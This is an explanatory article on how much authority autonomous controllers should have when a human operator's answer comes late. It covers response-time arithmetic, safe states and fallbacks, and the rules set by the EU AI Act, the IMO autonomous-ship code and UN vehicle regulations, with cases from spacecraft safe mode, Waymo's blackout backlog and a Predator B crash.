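# Which decisions an autonomous controller may take when human intervention is delayed

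## What changes when the human answer comes late

An autonomous controller is software that chooses and carries out control actions on a machine or plant. Such controllers steer spacecraft and driverless cars, and run pumps at unstaffed sites. Usually a person remains in charge and can approve, correct or stop what the software does. Often that person is a remote operator, who supervises, advises or drives the system from elsewhere. Because the operator's answer may arrive too late to help, someone must decide beforehand what the controller may do alone.

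Engineers may write a controller's rules by hand or train it on data. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that what control engineers call a controller, control law and plant, machine-learning researchers call an agent, policy and environment. One of their examples, the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, uses no machine learning. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It entered the fleet in 2014 and, by Hobbs and Li's count, had saved 13 pilots by the time they wrote.

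### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the human role refer to the control loop, in which a controller repeatedly observes a machine's state and acts on it. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the controller act and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find these spatial terms vague and replace them with a causal test of whether the process could produce its output without the person's contribution. If it could not, the person is a gate. If it could, but the person can still prevent or change the output, the person is a switch.

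On a widely used scale of automation, one level has the computer carry out its suggestion if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority. Baum and Laux see it as a change of kind, because a computer that needs approval waits until the human answers, while one with a veto window acts unless the human stops it in time.

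A controller behind a gate can't act until a human approves, even if acting is the only way to prevent the harm, whereas a controller with an off switch goes ahead unless a human stops it, even if the operator would have forbidden the action. The designer therefore has to choose a timeout action, which is what the controller does if no human has answered by the last safe moment. Doing nothing counts as a timeout action too, and in some situations it is the worst option.

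According to Baum and Laux, a person who responds slowly is still in the loop as long as they can intervene before the output takes effect. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for review is therefore still under direct human correction. Emergency braking in a car happens too fast for direct correction, but people can set the braking thresholds in advance and revise them after seeing how the car behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. A single car can combine these arrangements if it asks before changing lanes, picks its own route subject to override, and brakes without asking.

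### Available time and response time

Whether a human answer can help depends on two durations. Available time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. Response time runs from the controller's call for help to when the human's decision takes effect on the machine.

Available time depends on the plant and on the fault. The process industries use a close relative of it, process safety time, for which Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give a simple estimate:

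process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

They then check the estimate in a simulation of the plant, because real temperatures and pressures seldom change at a constant rate. The same alarm can also leave very different amounts of time to respond, so whether an operator is fast enough has to be judged for each fault that can set it off. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*, a conference abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a vessel with a pressure alarm. In its example, the operator has enough time to respond if an outlet is blocked, but if a bypass on the fuel gas line is open, the pressure passes the vessel's limit in under 60 seconds.

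Response time has more parts than people tend to allow for. Akintoye and Harrow use the formula "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act", which suits an operator sitting in the plant's own control room. Remote operation adds two journeys and often a queue, so that the full chain has seven parts:

- Detection: the controller recognises the fault and the operator notices the call. Any minutes the controller loses before calling have already come off the available time.
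- Transmission: the call and the sensor data travel to the operator.
- Queueing: the call waits while the operator deals with others.
- Understanding: the operator works out what has happened and how far it has gone.
- Deciding: the operator chooses an action, sometimes after consulting someone else.
- Return: the command travels back to the machine.
- Physical effect: a valve starts to close or a motor starts to slow.

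The last part is easy to count twice. A plant may need several minutes to come to rest after it receives the command. The available time ends at the last useful moment to act, so it already excludes those minutes, and the response time must not include them.

Human intervention counts as a safeguard only if the person can reliably respond in the time available. Regulators apply versions of this test. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, asks plants to set alarm levels so that operators have time to respond before the situation escalates. The American nuclear standard ANS-58.8, as summarized on the standards site GlobalSpec, gives criteria for deciding when an operator may perform a safety action and when the plant must perform it automatically.

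The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes feasible from reliable actions in its guidance on what operators must do by hand during a fire. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the available time, even in only one attempt out of three. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it under somewhat varying conditions with a high success rate. The NRC also asks for more time than a rehearsal takes, because a rehearsal rarely includes smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel.

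An average response time can hide late answers. If an operator answers nine calls in three minutes each and the tenth in an hour, the average is under nine minutes. But if 25 minutes are available for each answer, one in ten comes too late.

Akintoye and Harrow simulated a chemical plant compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C, then closed a refrigerant valve and tracked the rise in temperature. For this hazard and two others, the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guide recommends as the minimum for an operator's response to a safety alarm. They concluded that none of the three alarms could count as an effective layer of protection, though an operator would still have been expected to answer them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing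 harm but lack the means to do it.

### Five causes of delay

Distance sets a minimum delay that more staff or training cannot reduce. Mars is between 55.7 and 401 million kilometres from Earth, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*. Radio signals travel at 299,792 kilometres a second, so they take about 3.1 minutes to cross the shortest distance and 22.3 minutes to cross the longest. A question and its answer therefore spend between 6.2 and 44.6 minutes in transit, and the time people on Earth take to decide adds to that.

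A broken link is harder to plan for because nobody knows when it will be restored. A drone that flies behind a ridge may lose contact with its pilot for ten seconds or for the rest of the flight. Hobbs and Li use a third term, "out of the loop", for a controller that acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. They think such a controller may suit situations where regular communication with an operator is not possible.

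When there are too few operators, requests for help pile up even if the communication link works perfectly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing reports that at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, that an ambulance lost 40 minutes, and that the surge slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders.

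If one operator needs two minutes per request and twenty cars send requests at once, the last car waits 38 minutes. A company with enough operators for an ordinary day can still have too few during a blackout, because it causes many cars to send requests at the same time.

An inattentive operator can answer late even when no other requests are waiting. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a chapter on autonomous weapons, gives the example of an uncrewed vessel crossing very deep ocean at a few knots, with long periods in which nothing happens to hold anyone's attention. Devitt considers such slow systems a problem for human responsibility, as are very fast ones and large groups operating in parallel.

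When someone has to carry out the remedy by hand, travel time adds to the delay. The NRC counts walking to the equipment as part of the time an action takes, along with fetching tools and checking that the action worked. It also notes that the right person may be on the far side of the plant when a fire starts. If the site is unattended, someone has to drive there.

### An invented pumping station

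In an invented example, an unattended pumping station loses its cooling when its temperature is 60 °C. The temperature then rises by 1 °C a minute, and damage begins at 90 °C. Shutting the station down takes 5 minutes, during which the temperature keeps rising.

| Minute | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 °C | Cooling fails; the controller calls the remote operator and a technician |
| 25 | 85 °C | Last moment to start a shutdown |
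| 30 | 90 °C | Damage begins if the station is still running |
| 50 | 110 °C, if the rise continues | The technician arrives |

Akintoye and Harrow's formula gives (90 − 60) ÷ 1, or 30 minutes. The shutdown takes the last five, leaving 25 minutes available. The remote operator answers within that time in 90% of cases. The technician arrives 25 minutes too late to prevent the damage, but someone will still have to repair the cooling.

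Ninety per cent reliability is ordinary for this kind of safeguard. HSE gives one failure in ten demands as typical for an operator action and one in a hundred as the best a plant should claim. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives a risk reduction factor of up to ten for the basic class of alarms that depend on a person. The operator is therefore worth having, but in the remaining one case in ten, the outcome depends on the timeout action. If the controller needs approval to shut down, the station overheats. If it may shut down at minute 25 unless the operator objects, the station stops in time, but it also stops when the operator would have had good reason to keep the pumps running.

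Shutdown costs 10 units and damage costs 500. Whether this difference justifies shutting down the pump depends on the probability of each outcome as well as its cost, and on whether stopping the pump harms anyone downstream.

Distance alone can change which decisions the controller may take. If the same station were on Mars, the signals' round trip would leave the operator just under 19 of the 25 available minutes when Mars is nearest Earth. When Mars is farthest away, the round trip would take longer than 25 minutes, so no operator on Earth could respond in time.

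### Four views and five questions

Engineers, regulators and philosophers have given four main answers to the question of what a controller may do before a person can reply.

- It may do only what a person can still stop in time.
- It should use its fallback, the prepared action for when normal control fails, to reach a safe state, a condition the system can hold without further decisions and without causing harm, at least until a person can act.
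- It may do anything inside an approved envelope, the set of actions and conditions that people have authorised in advance for it to use without asking.
- It should estimate the costs of acting now and of waiting, and take the course with the lower expected cost.

At the pumping station, all four might lead to a shutdown at minute 25, for different reasons. In harder cases they lead to different decisions, and most of the disagreement is over five questions.

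Allowing a controller to take any action that a person can still stop is of little use if the person often responds too late to stop it. Whether the rule works therefore depends on how long people take to respond, in slow cases as well as typical ones.

Stopping to wait for a human is dangerous when there is no safe state to stop in. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply switch off its engines. It also matters whether stopping is reversible, meaning that people can undo its effects at acceptable cost within a stated time.

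A remote operator can handle some risks, for example by stopping a pump. Other risks, such as a broken part that must be replaced, need local presence, meaning a qualified person at the machine who can see, touch and repair it.

A controller escalates when it hands a decision or a warning to a human. Escalation does no good if it comes too late, and too many calls create a queue like the one in San Francisco.

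An override is a human command that stops, replaces or reverses what the controller is doing. Delay raises the question of how an override should work when the operator's information is out of date. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the operator would be looking at data 22 minutes old, and the command would take another 22 minutes to arrive.

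## The view that a machine may do only what a person can stop in time

On the strictest of the four views, a controller may take an action only if a person can still stop it, or undo its effects, before harm follows. This condition holds if a person approves each action beforehand, or has an off switch and enough time to use it. If a person could not respond in time, the controller must not act, even if it would probably choose well.

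Much of the thinking behind the view comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it is called meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most parties accept the ideal but disagree about how to apply it, and it is not yet part of international humanitarian law.

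Liu and Xu report a definition of human control from Boardman and Butcher, under which people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence a system and so reduce harm, now or in the future. An engineer who corrects the software after an accident might satisfy this definition, but the strict view requires that someone could have prevented the accident itself.

### The case for tying permission to human reach

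When a machine causes harm, someone should answer for it, but it is hard to blame a person who had no chance to prevent it, such as an operator whose screen shows a collision only after it has happened. If the rules allow actions that nobody can stop, there will be accidents for which nobody on duty is answerable.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave this concern a theoretical basis in 2018. Their account, according to Liu and Xu, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against the action, and that mechanism is the person's own.

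A braking system that stops for a child but not for a plastic bag arguably responds to reasons in this sense, and its designers might own the mechanism even though no one touches the brake. Liu and Xu accept that meaningful human control can keep people accountable without direct and constant control by an operator. The strict view therefore needs a further premise, that a designer's responsibility for a general rule cannot replace an operator's responsibility for the particular case. One reason to accept this premise is that a designer may have set the rule years earlier, knowing nothing of the case. Another is that a large organisation can spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. Naming more supervisors doesn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues wrote out who oversees what in an example of automated hiring and found that responsibility could dissipate between two officially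 designated overseers.

A separate argument concerns situations that no one foresaw. Liu and Xu describe a "rule blind zone", which a system enters when its surroundings change beyond the scope of its preset rules and only flexible human judgement can help. For example, a pump controller may have a sound rule for overheating but no way to detect that firefighters are using the water it supplies, which an operator who has just spoken to the fire service would know.

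This argument works only if the operator knows something the controller doesn't or understands the situation better. A remote operator may see little more than the controller's own sensor readings. Gaube and colleagues add that people who rely on automation get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Unusual events can also overload the people meant to handle them, as happened with Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

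The argument from hidden risk is the best supported of the three, because it doesn't depend on a theory of blame or on how good human judgement is. Gaube and colleagues warn that a supervisor who cannot intervene creates an illusion of control, and that organisations may then blame the supervisor for a failure instead of the designers. The illusion can also distort a safety calculation. If a plant claims HSE's tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm that its operator never has time to answer, the true risk is ten times what it claimed. A regulator who required that the operator be able to intervene in time would discover this before approving the plant.

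### What makes an intervention feasible

Gaube and colleagues' framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It separates monitoring from intervention and gives conditions for each. Successful monitoring has three:

- Information availability: the overseer can get the relevant signs of trouble in time. The authors note that the delay between a sign and a possible failure limits the chance to intervene.
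- Information detection: the overseer notices those signs, which poor displays, tiredness or lack of training can prevent.
- Information interpretation: the overseer judges correctly how likely and how serious the trouble is.

Intervention also requires that the overseer be capable and that intervening be feasible. A capable overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation correctly, and coordinates with anyone who shares the task. Feasibility depends on whether an action is available in the current situation and would address the risk. It also varies with how often the overseer must intervene, how much time and effort each intervention takes, what it costs, how urgent it is, what harm a wrong intervention or none would do, and which policies apply.

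An operator with a working stop button may still not stop the machine in time, even if the signal delay is short. She may fear the consequences of a false alarm, believe that a colleague is dealing with the problem, or need to intervene so often that she falls behind.

The framework does not set a number for how quick or reliable the overseer must be. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps in the oversight arrangements. They did not measure whether overseers who meet the conditions prevent more harm. The NRC's fire guidance comes closer to a usable test, since it calls for different crews to succeed repeatedly in the time available.

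### How the European Union writes it into law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some used in critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able "to intervene in the operation" of the system, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

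Article 14 is weaker than the strict view. It requires a means of stopping the system but sets no time limit, so a system could comply while taking some actions faster than anyone could stop them. It also requires these oversight abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The oversight duties do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the "AI Omnibus", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI used as a safety component of a product, the date is 2 August 2028 under the provisional deal that legislators reached in May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

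The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrows what counts as a safety function. Under its recitals, an AI system has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended only for automation, convenience or better performance. Whether Article 14 covers a particular controller may therefore depend partly on the purpose its provider declares.

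The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 has a more concrete rule for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse trucks. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information from it remotely and command it only to start, stop or move to a safe position and state. These commands must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention.

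The Regulation requires that the machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This comes close to the strict view, but the supervisor need not watch continuously, and the machine carries out its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. The Regulation ensures that a person can stop the job as a whole, though some individual movements may still be too quick to prevent.

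### A ship's master on shore

The rules for autonomous ships rely more on a particular person. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032.

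Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, though only one may be responsible at a time. A new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

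Under the code, those who are responsible must be able to act. The master should have the means to intervene when necessary, and the crew or remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions, with "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The code doesn't specify a time in minutes. It should also be possible to override the navigation system by simple, independent means that give control immediately.

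The code requires a person's approval before some decisions and lets people override others. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. Once the plan is approved, the system may steer along the route and avoid collisions on its own, while people monitor it and can take over.

The communication link may fail, so the code also covers what should happen when nobody can take over. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. Operators should monitor the link, and if it drops or degrades, the response should include entering a fallback state when necessary. A fallback state is a preplanned condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to hold it until people regain secure control. Its machinery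 should tolerate losing the link, and it should be possible to drop anchor remotely or automatically. If the ship goes beyond its planned fallback states, contingency plans apply.

These provisions contain an exception to the rule that operators must always be able to take over. When the link is down and nobody is on board, the master ashore is still responsible but cannot intervene, so the ship must reach its fallback state alone. IMO thus applies the strict view while the link works and relies on actions planned in advance for the machine when the link fails. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the ship classification company DNV, Kasimatis lists fallback arrangements and the division of responsibility between ship, master and remote centre among the important open questions.

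### Slower machines, more operators or someone nearby

A company can satisfy the strict view by slowing the machine down. Suppose a delivery robot can detect an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and its remote operator needs 8 seconds to stop it. Even if the robot could stop instantly on command, it could not safely travel faster than 5 metres a second (40 ÷ 8), or 18 kilometres an hour. Halving the operator's response time would double the permitted speed, so the company has a commercial reason to improve its supervision.

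The company can also employ more people. If the twenty cars in the earlier example all need an answer within six minutes, one operator can deal with only three of them. The company therefore needs seven operators on duty, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Under IMO's code, a regulator that has approved a remote centre to control one ship may need to review the assumptions behind that approval when the centre adds a second.

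Where neither is enough, someone has to be nearby. The IMO code bars remote operators from any duty they can't carry out safely and effectively from the centre. A person at the machine avoids the delay of a radio link and can often act when the link is down, but staffing every site removes much of the reason for building unattended sites.

### Hazards that outrun any person

The main objection to this view is that some hazards develop faster than any person can respond. If the machine may not act alone in those cases, no one can prevent the harm. The F-16's ground collision system has saved pilots because it takes control without waiting for them. A version that needed approval would be useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness. This view would also forbid a version that acted unless the pilot objected, because an unconscious pilot can't object.

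Liu and Xu recommend giving AI full authority over low-risk routine work, requiring human supervision at moderate risk, and leaving the final decision to people in high-risk operations. But many fast hazards are high-risk, so this approach requires a human decision in some of the cases where waiting does the most damage.

Supporters of the view can reply that an operation nobody can stop in time should be redesigned or refused a licence. A chemical plant can store less of a dangerous substance, and a vehicle can drive more slowly. The IMO code likewise calls for designers to eliminate hazards wherever possible through inherently safe design, and to mitigate only what remains. Supporters can therefore argue that a regulator should not have to choose between machine action and disaster, because someone created that choice by approving a process that moves too fast.

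The reply is convincing when the operation itself creates the hazard and people can do without it or run it differently. Refusing to license a plant, for example, removes the risk that it will explode. But the reply fails when the hazard would exist anyway. If automatic braking were banned, there would still be children in the road, and if the F-16 system were banned, pilots would still fly the same aircraft near the ground. Refusing a licence can also cause harm if people depend on the service.

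Gaube and colleagues do not say what regulators or designers should do where meaningful oversight is not achievable. But they suggest that groups of interacting AI systems, which people may be unable to oversee in real time, might need guardrails built in before deployment. A supporter who accepts such guardrails in place of a person on duty has moved towards the view that a machine may act within limits approved in advance.

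### The pumping station under the strict rule

If the controller needs approval to shut down, the operator answers too late in 10% of cooling failures. Each of those failures causes a loss of 500 units, which averages 50 units over all cooling failures.

A possible solution is to let the controller shut the pumps down at minute 25 unless the operator objects. Whether the strict rule allows this depends on what "can stop" means. If it means that an operator can usually stop the shutdown, being able to do so 90% of the time might be enough. If it means that someone can stop it on this occasion, the controller must not shut the pumps down when no one has answered by minute 25. But no one can stop the pumps from running on and overheating either, so the strict rule rules out both options and gives no way to choose between them.

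The shutdown is easier to permit if people can undo its effects in time. If a tank downstream holds two hours' supply, an operator who answers an hour late can still arrange another source before anyone runs out of water. If the station drains an occupied tunnel that floods within minutes, a late answer is no use, and supporters of the view would not have licensed the station as it stands. They could ask its owner for one of these changes:

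| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add a second operator, also 90% reliable, whose failures are independent of the first's | Both fail to answer in 1% of cases, so the average damage falls from 50 units to 5 per failure |
| Run the pumps more slowly, so that a cooling failure heats the station by 0.5 °C a minute | Available time rises from 25 to 55 minutes, and the technician, who arrives at minute 50, can start the shutdown |
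| Base a technician 20 minutes away | Someone reaches the site 5 minutes before the last moment to start a shutdown |

The figure for two operators is optimistic, because one broken link or regional power cut could keep both from answering. Slower pumping avoids this problem if someone has already called the technician, but the station then moves less water every day to stay safe during a rare cooling failure.

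Slower pumping would even let someone on Earth intervene in time at a station on Mars. When the planets are farthest apart, the signals' round trip takes 44.6 of the 55 minutes, which leaves about ten minutes for someone to notice the call, understand it and decide.

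## The view that the machine should stop in a safe state and wait

When nobody answers in time, supporters of safe stopping would let a controller only use its fallback and then wait for a person. They would not let it try to repair the fault or continue the job. The IMO's code adopts this rule for ships that lose their link to shore, but spacecraft, cars and uncrewed aircraft have used versions of it for longer.

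### The case for one prepared action

A controller that tries to fix its own faults has to identify the fault, choose a remedy and carry it out, and it can go wrong at each step. With 20 possible faults and six remedies, there are 120 pairings, most of them wrong. If every fault leads to the same shutdown, engineers have 20 cases to test, and they know the right result in each. They can also rehearse the shutdown on the real machine.

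The controller can also stop the machine without diagnosing the fault. It only has to detect that a temperature, voltage or position has left its normal range. Stopping is therefore useful against faults that no one foresaw, provided they affect something the controller measures.

Stopping also gives the person time to think. A driver who takes over a parked car can spend ten minutes working out what happened. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, describe two problems with asking a driver to take over a moving car at short notice. The driver hasn't been following the situation and has no time to catch up, and because automation tends to fail in complex, worst-case situations, the request comes when the driver is least able to cope. They prefer a car that plans its handovers and pulls over if the driver isn't ready.

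This argument fails in surroundings where the machine cannot pause. Frizell and Weir advise against copying the car's arrangement on a warship, where battle damage may force a sudden handover.

Supporters also want to leave the main decisions to a person. After a controller stops a pump, the operator can still decide whether to repair it, or whether customers need water badly enough to justify running it hot. But if customers run out of water before the operator responds, the controller has in effect already chosen to protect the pump rather than supply them.

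### Four conditions for a safe state

Whether stopping leaves the decision open depends on the state in which the machine stops. That state has to meet four conditions:

- The controller can reach it from any operating condition, including with the fault that made it stop. It must also get there within the available time.
- The machine can stay in it without further decisions. A parked car can do so for days, but a circling aircraft only until its fuel runs low, so the operator must be able to respond before then.
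- It harms no one nearby. A stopped car can cause a collision or get in the way of emergency services, as happened in San Francisco.
- People can recover the machine from it. They need to be able to contact the machine or reach it, find out what went wrong and restart it.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A car that brakes in its lane stops within seconds, but traffic may hit it from behind. It would be safer in a lay-by, but if it is damaged it may not get that far. Designers therefore often prepare several safe states and have the controller choose the best one it can still reach. Each added state requires some of the choosing and testing that a single shutdown avoids.

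### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft far from Earth may have to protect itself for hours before anyone knows that something is wrong. Its software does this by entering safe mode. The details differ between missions, but the process usually has these parts:

- Trigger: software watches the battery, temperatures, the craft's orientation and the health of its computers. It may first try a small remedy, such as switching to a spare part. If that fails, or if the fault threatens the whole craft, it starts safe mode. Many craft also respond to a long silence from Earth, since their own receiver may have failed.
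- Switching off: the computer halts the planned sequence of commands and turns off science instruments and other equipment that the craft can do without.
- Power: a solar-powered craft turns its panels towards the Sun. A craft with a nuclear power source has to keep its consumption below what the source supplies.
- Temperature: heaters protect parts that cold would damage, such as batteries and propellant lines. The craft also holds an orientation that its designers know it can survive.
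- Contact: the craft keeps its receiver on and sends basic data at a low rate. Many use a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth without precise aim.

Engineers then study the data, look for the cause and restore the craft in steps.

NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Mission staff lost contact for 81 minutes. When the signal returned, the probe had switched from its main computer to the backup and was waiting for instructions. It was 4.9 billion kilometres away, so sending a command and receiving a reply took about nine hours.

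NASA found no broken hardware and traced the fault to a timing flaw in a sequence of commands. The probe resumed its science work on 7 July, about three days after the fault, a period long enough for at most eight exchanges with Earth. It missed some observations planned for those days but made the flyby on schedule.

Recovery from safe mode can take months. NASA kept its Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in safe mode from August to December 2009 while engineers worked out how to protect it from repeated computer resets. The orbiter could wait that long because it had power, warmth and a working radio, and nobody nearby depended on it.

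Even in space, waiting can sometimes mean losing too much. If New Horizons had paused for three days starting on the day of its Pluto flyby, it would have missed its main observations of the planet. Engineers therefore set the probe to recover by itself and resume its programme during the days around closest approach.

### The minimal risk condition of a self-driving car

A safe state is harder to find for a car because other vehicles are moving around the car. The industry calls this state the minimal risk condition. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At SAE's Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal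 risk condition without that person.

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests the lowest possible risk, but a vehicle may meet the definition without achieving that. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, it defined the term as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a fast lane at night might satisfy the June version if driving on would have been worse, even if stopping on the shoulder would have been safer than either. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has also criticised SAE's term as ambiguous.

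UN Regulation 157 applies this idea as a timed procedure. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

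If the system can't continue, it sends the driver a transition demand, which is a request to take over:

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warns the driver, suspends any film or other distraction on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
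| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and slows, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second |
| At a standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on, and does not move again without manual input |

The driver can override the system at any time. When the system is due to stop driving, for example at a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough that the car would halt before the exit if the driver did not respond. After a severe failure, it may start the stopping manoeuvre at once.

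At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and it needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes steadily at the normal limit. The system must therefore keep the car safe for more than half a kilometre after asking the driver to take over. A system whose cameras have failed may be unable to do that, which is why the regulation allows an immediate stop after a severe failure. In the ordinary case, the car slows down if the driver misses the deadline, so nobody has to prove that ten seconds are enough for every driver.

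A newer set of UN rules also covers cars with nobody ready to take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. They consist of a technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

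The new rules use the more accurate term "mitigated risk condition". *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that only some features need a person who can take over. If no one responds, a car using such a feature must go to a mitigated risk condition by itself.

According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the performance rules set out when a car must stop in a safe state, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. Regulators will rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and reports from cars in use, according to the drafting history in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information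 on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

This flexibility lets a capable car choose a better place to stop, but it makes the condition about harm to others hard to enforce. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting duties in April 2026, when the text was still a draft. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. If that gap remains, regulators might not learn how often cars stop where someone may hit them.

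SAE also proposed guidance for cars that leave the conditions they can handle (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Under the proposal, the car should aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it, whether or not a person is ready to take over.

### When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its nearest equivalent to a safe state is a flight plan that needs no pilot. Before take-off, the operator loads a lost-link profile with a route, altitudes, places to circle and a place to land. If the link stays down for longer than a set period, a typical aircraft takes these steps:

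1. It changes the code on its transponder, the radio device that identifies it to air traffic control, to show that it has lost its link.
2. It flies at a planned altitude to a planned point and circles there while it tries to reconnect.
3. If the link does not return in time, it flies to a chosen airfield and lands, or goes to an area where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The profile protects other aircraft only if air traffic control knows it, because nobody can ask the aircraft where it will go next. Fuel also limits how long the aircraft can circle. With two hours of fuel and a 40-minute flight to the airfield, it can wait at most 80 minutes, less whatever reserve the operator requires.

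*Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes a case in which such a procedure failed. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling the US border in Arizona at night. While transferring control between two operator positions, its pilot skipped a checklist and accidentally shut off the fuel, which stopped the engine. The aircraft switched to battery power and, to save electricity, turned off some equipment, including its satellite link and transponder.

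The pilot expected the aircraft to follow its lost-link profile until the link returned, or to fly home by itself. But the profile did not include a return to the departure airport, and it differed from the one the US aviation authority had approved. The pilot had not told air traffic control about the change. Air traffic control lost radar contact at about 3:39 a.m., as the aircraft descended below the airspace reserved for it. The aircraft crashed about eleven minutes later, within 91 metres of a house.

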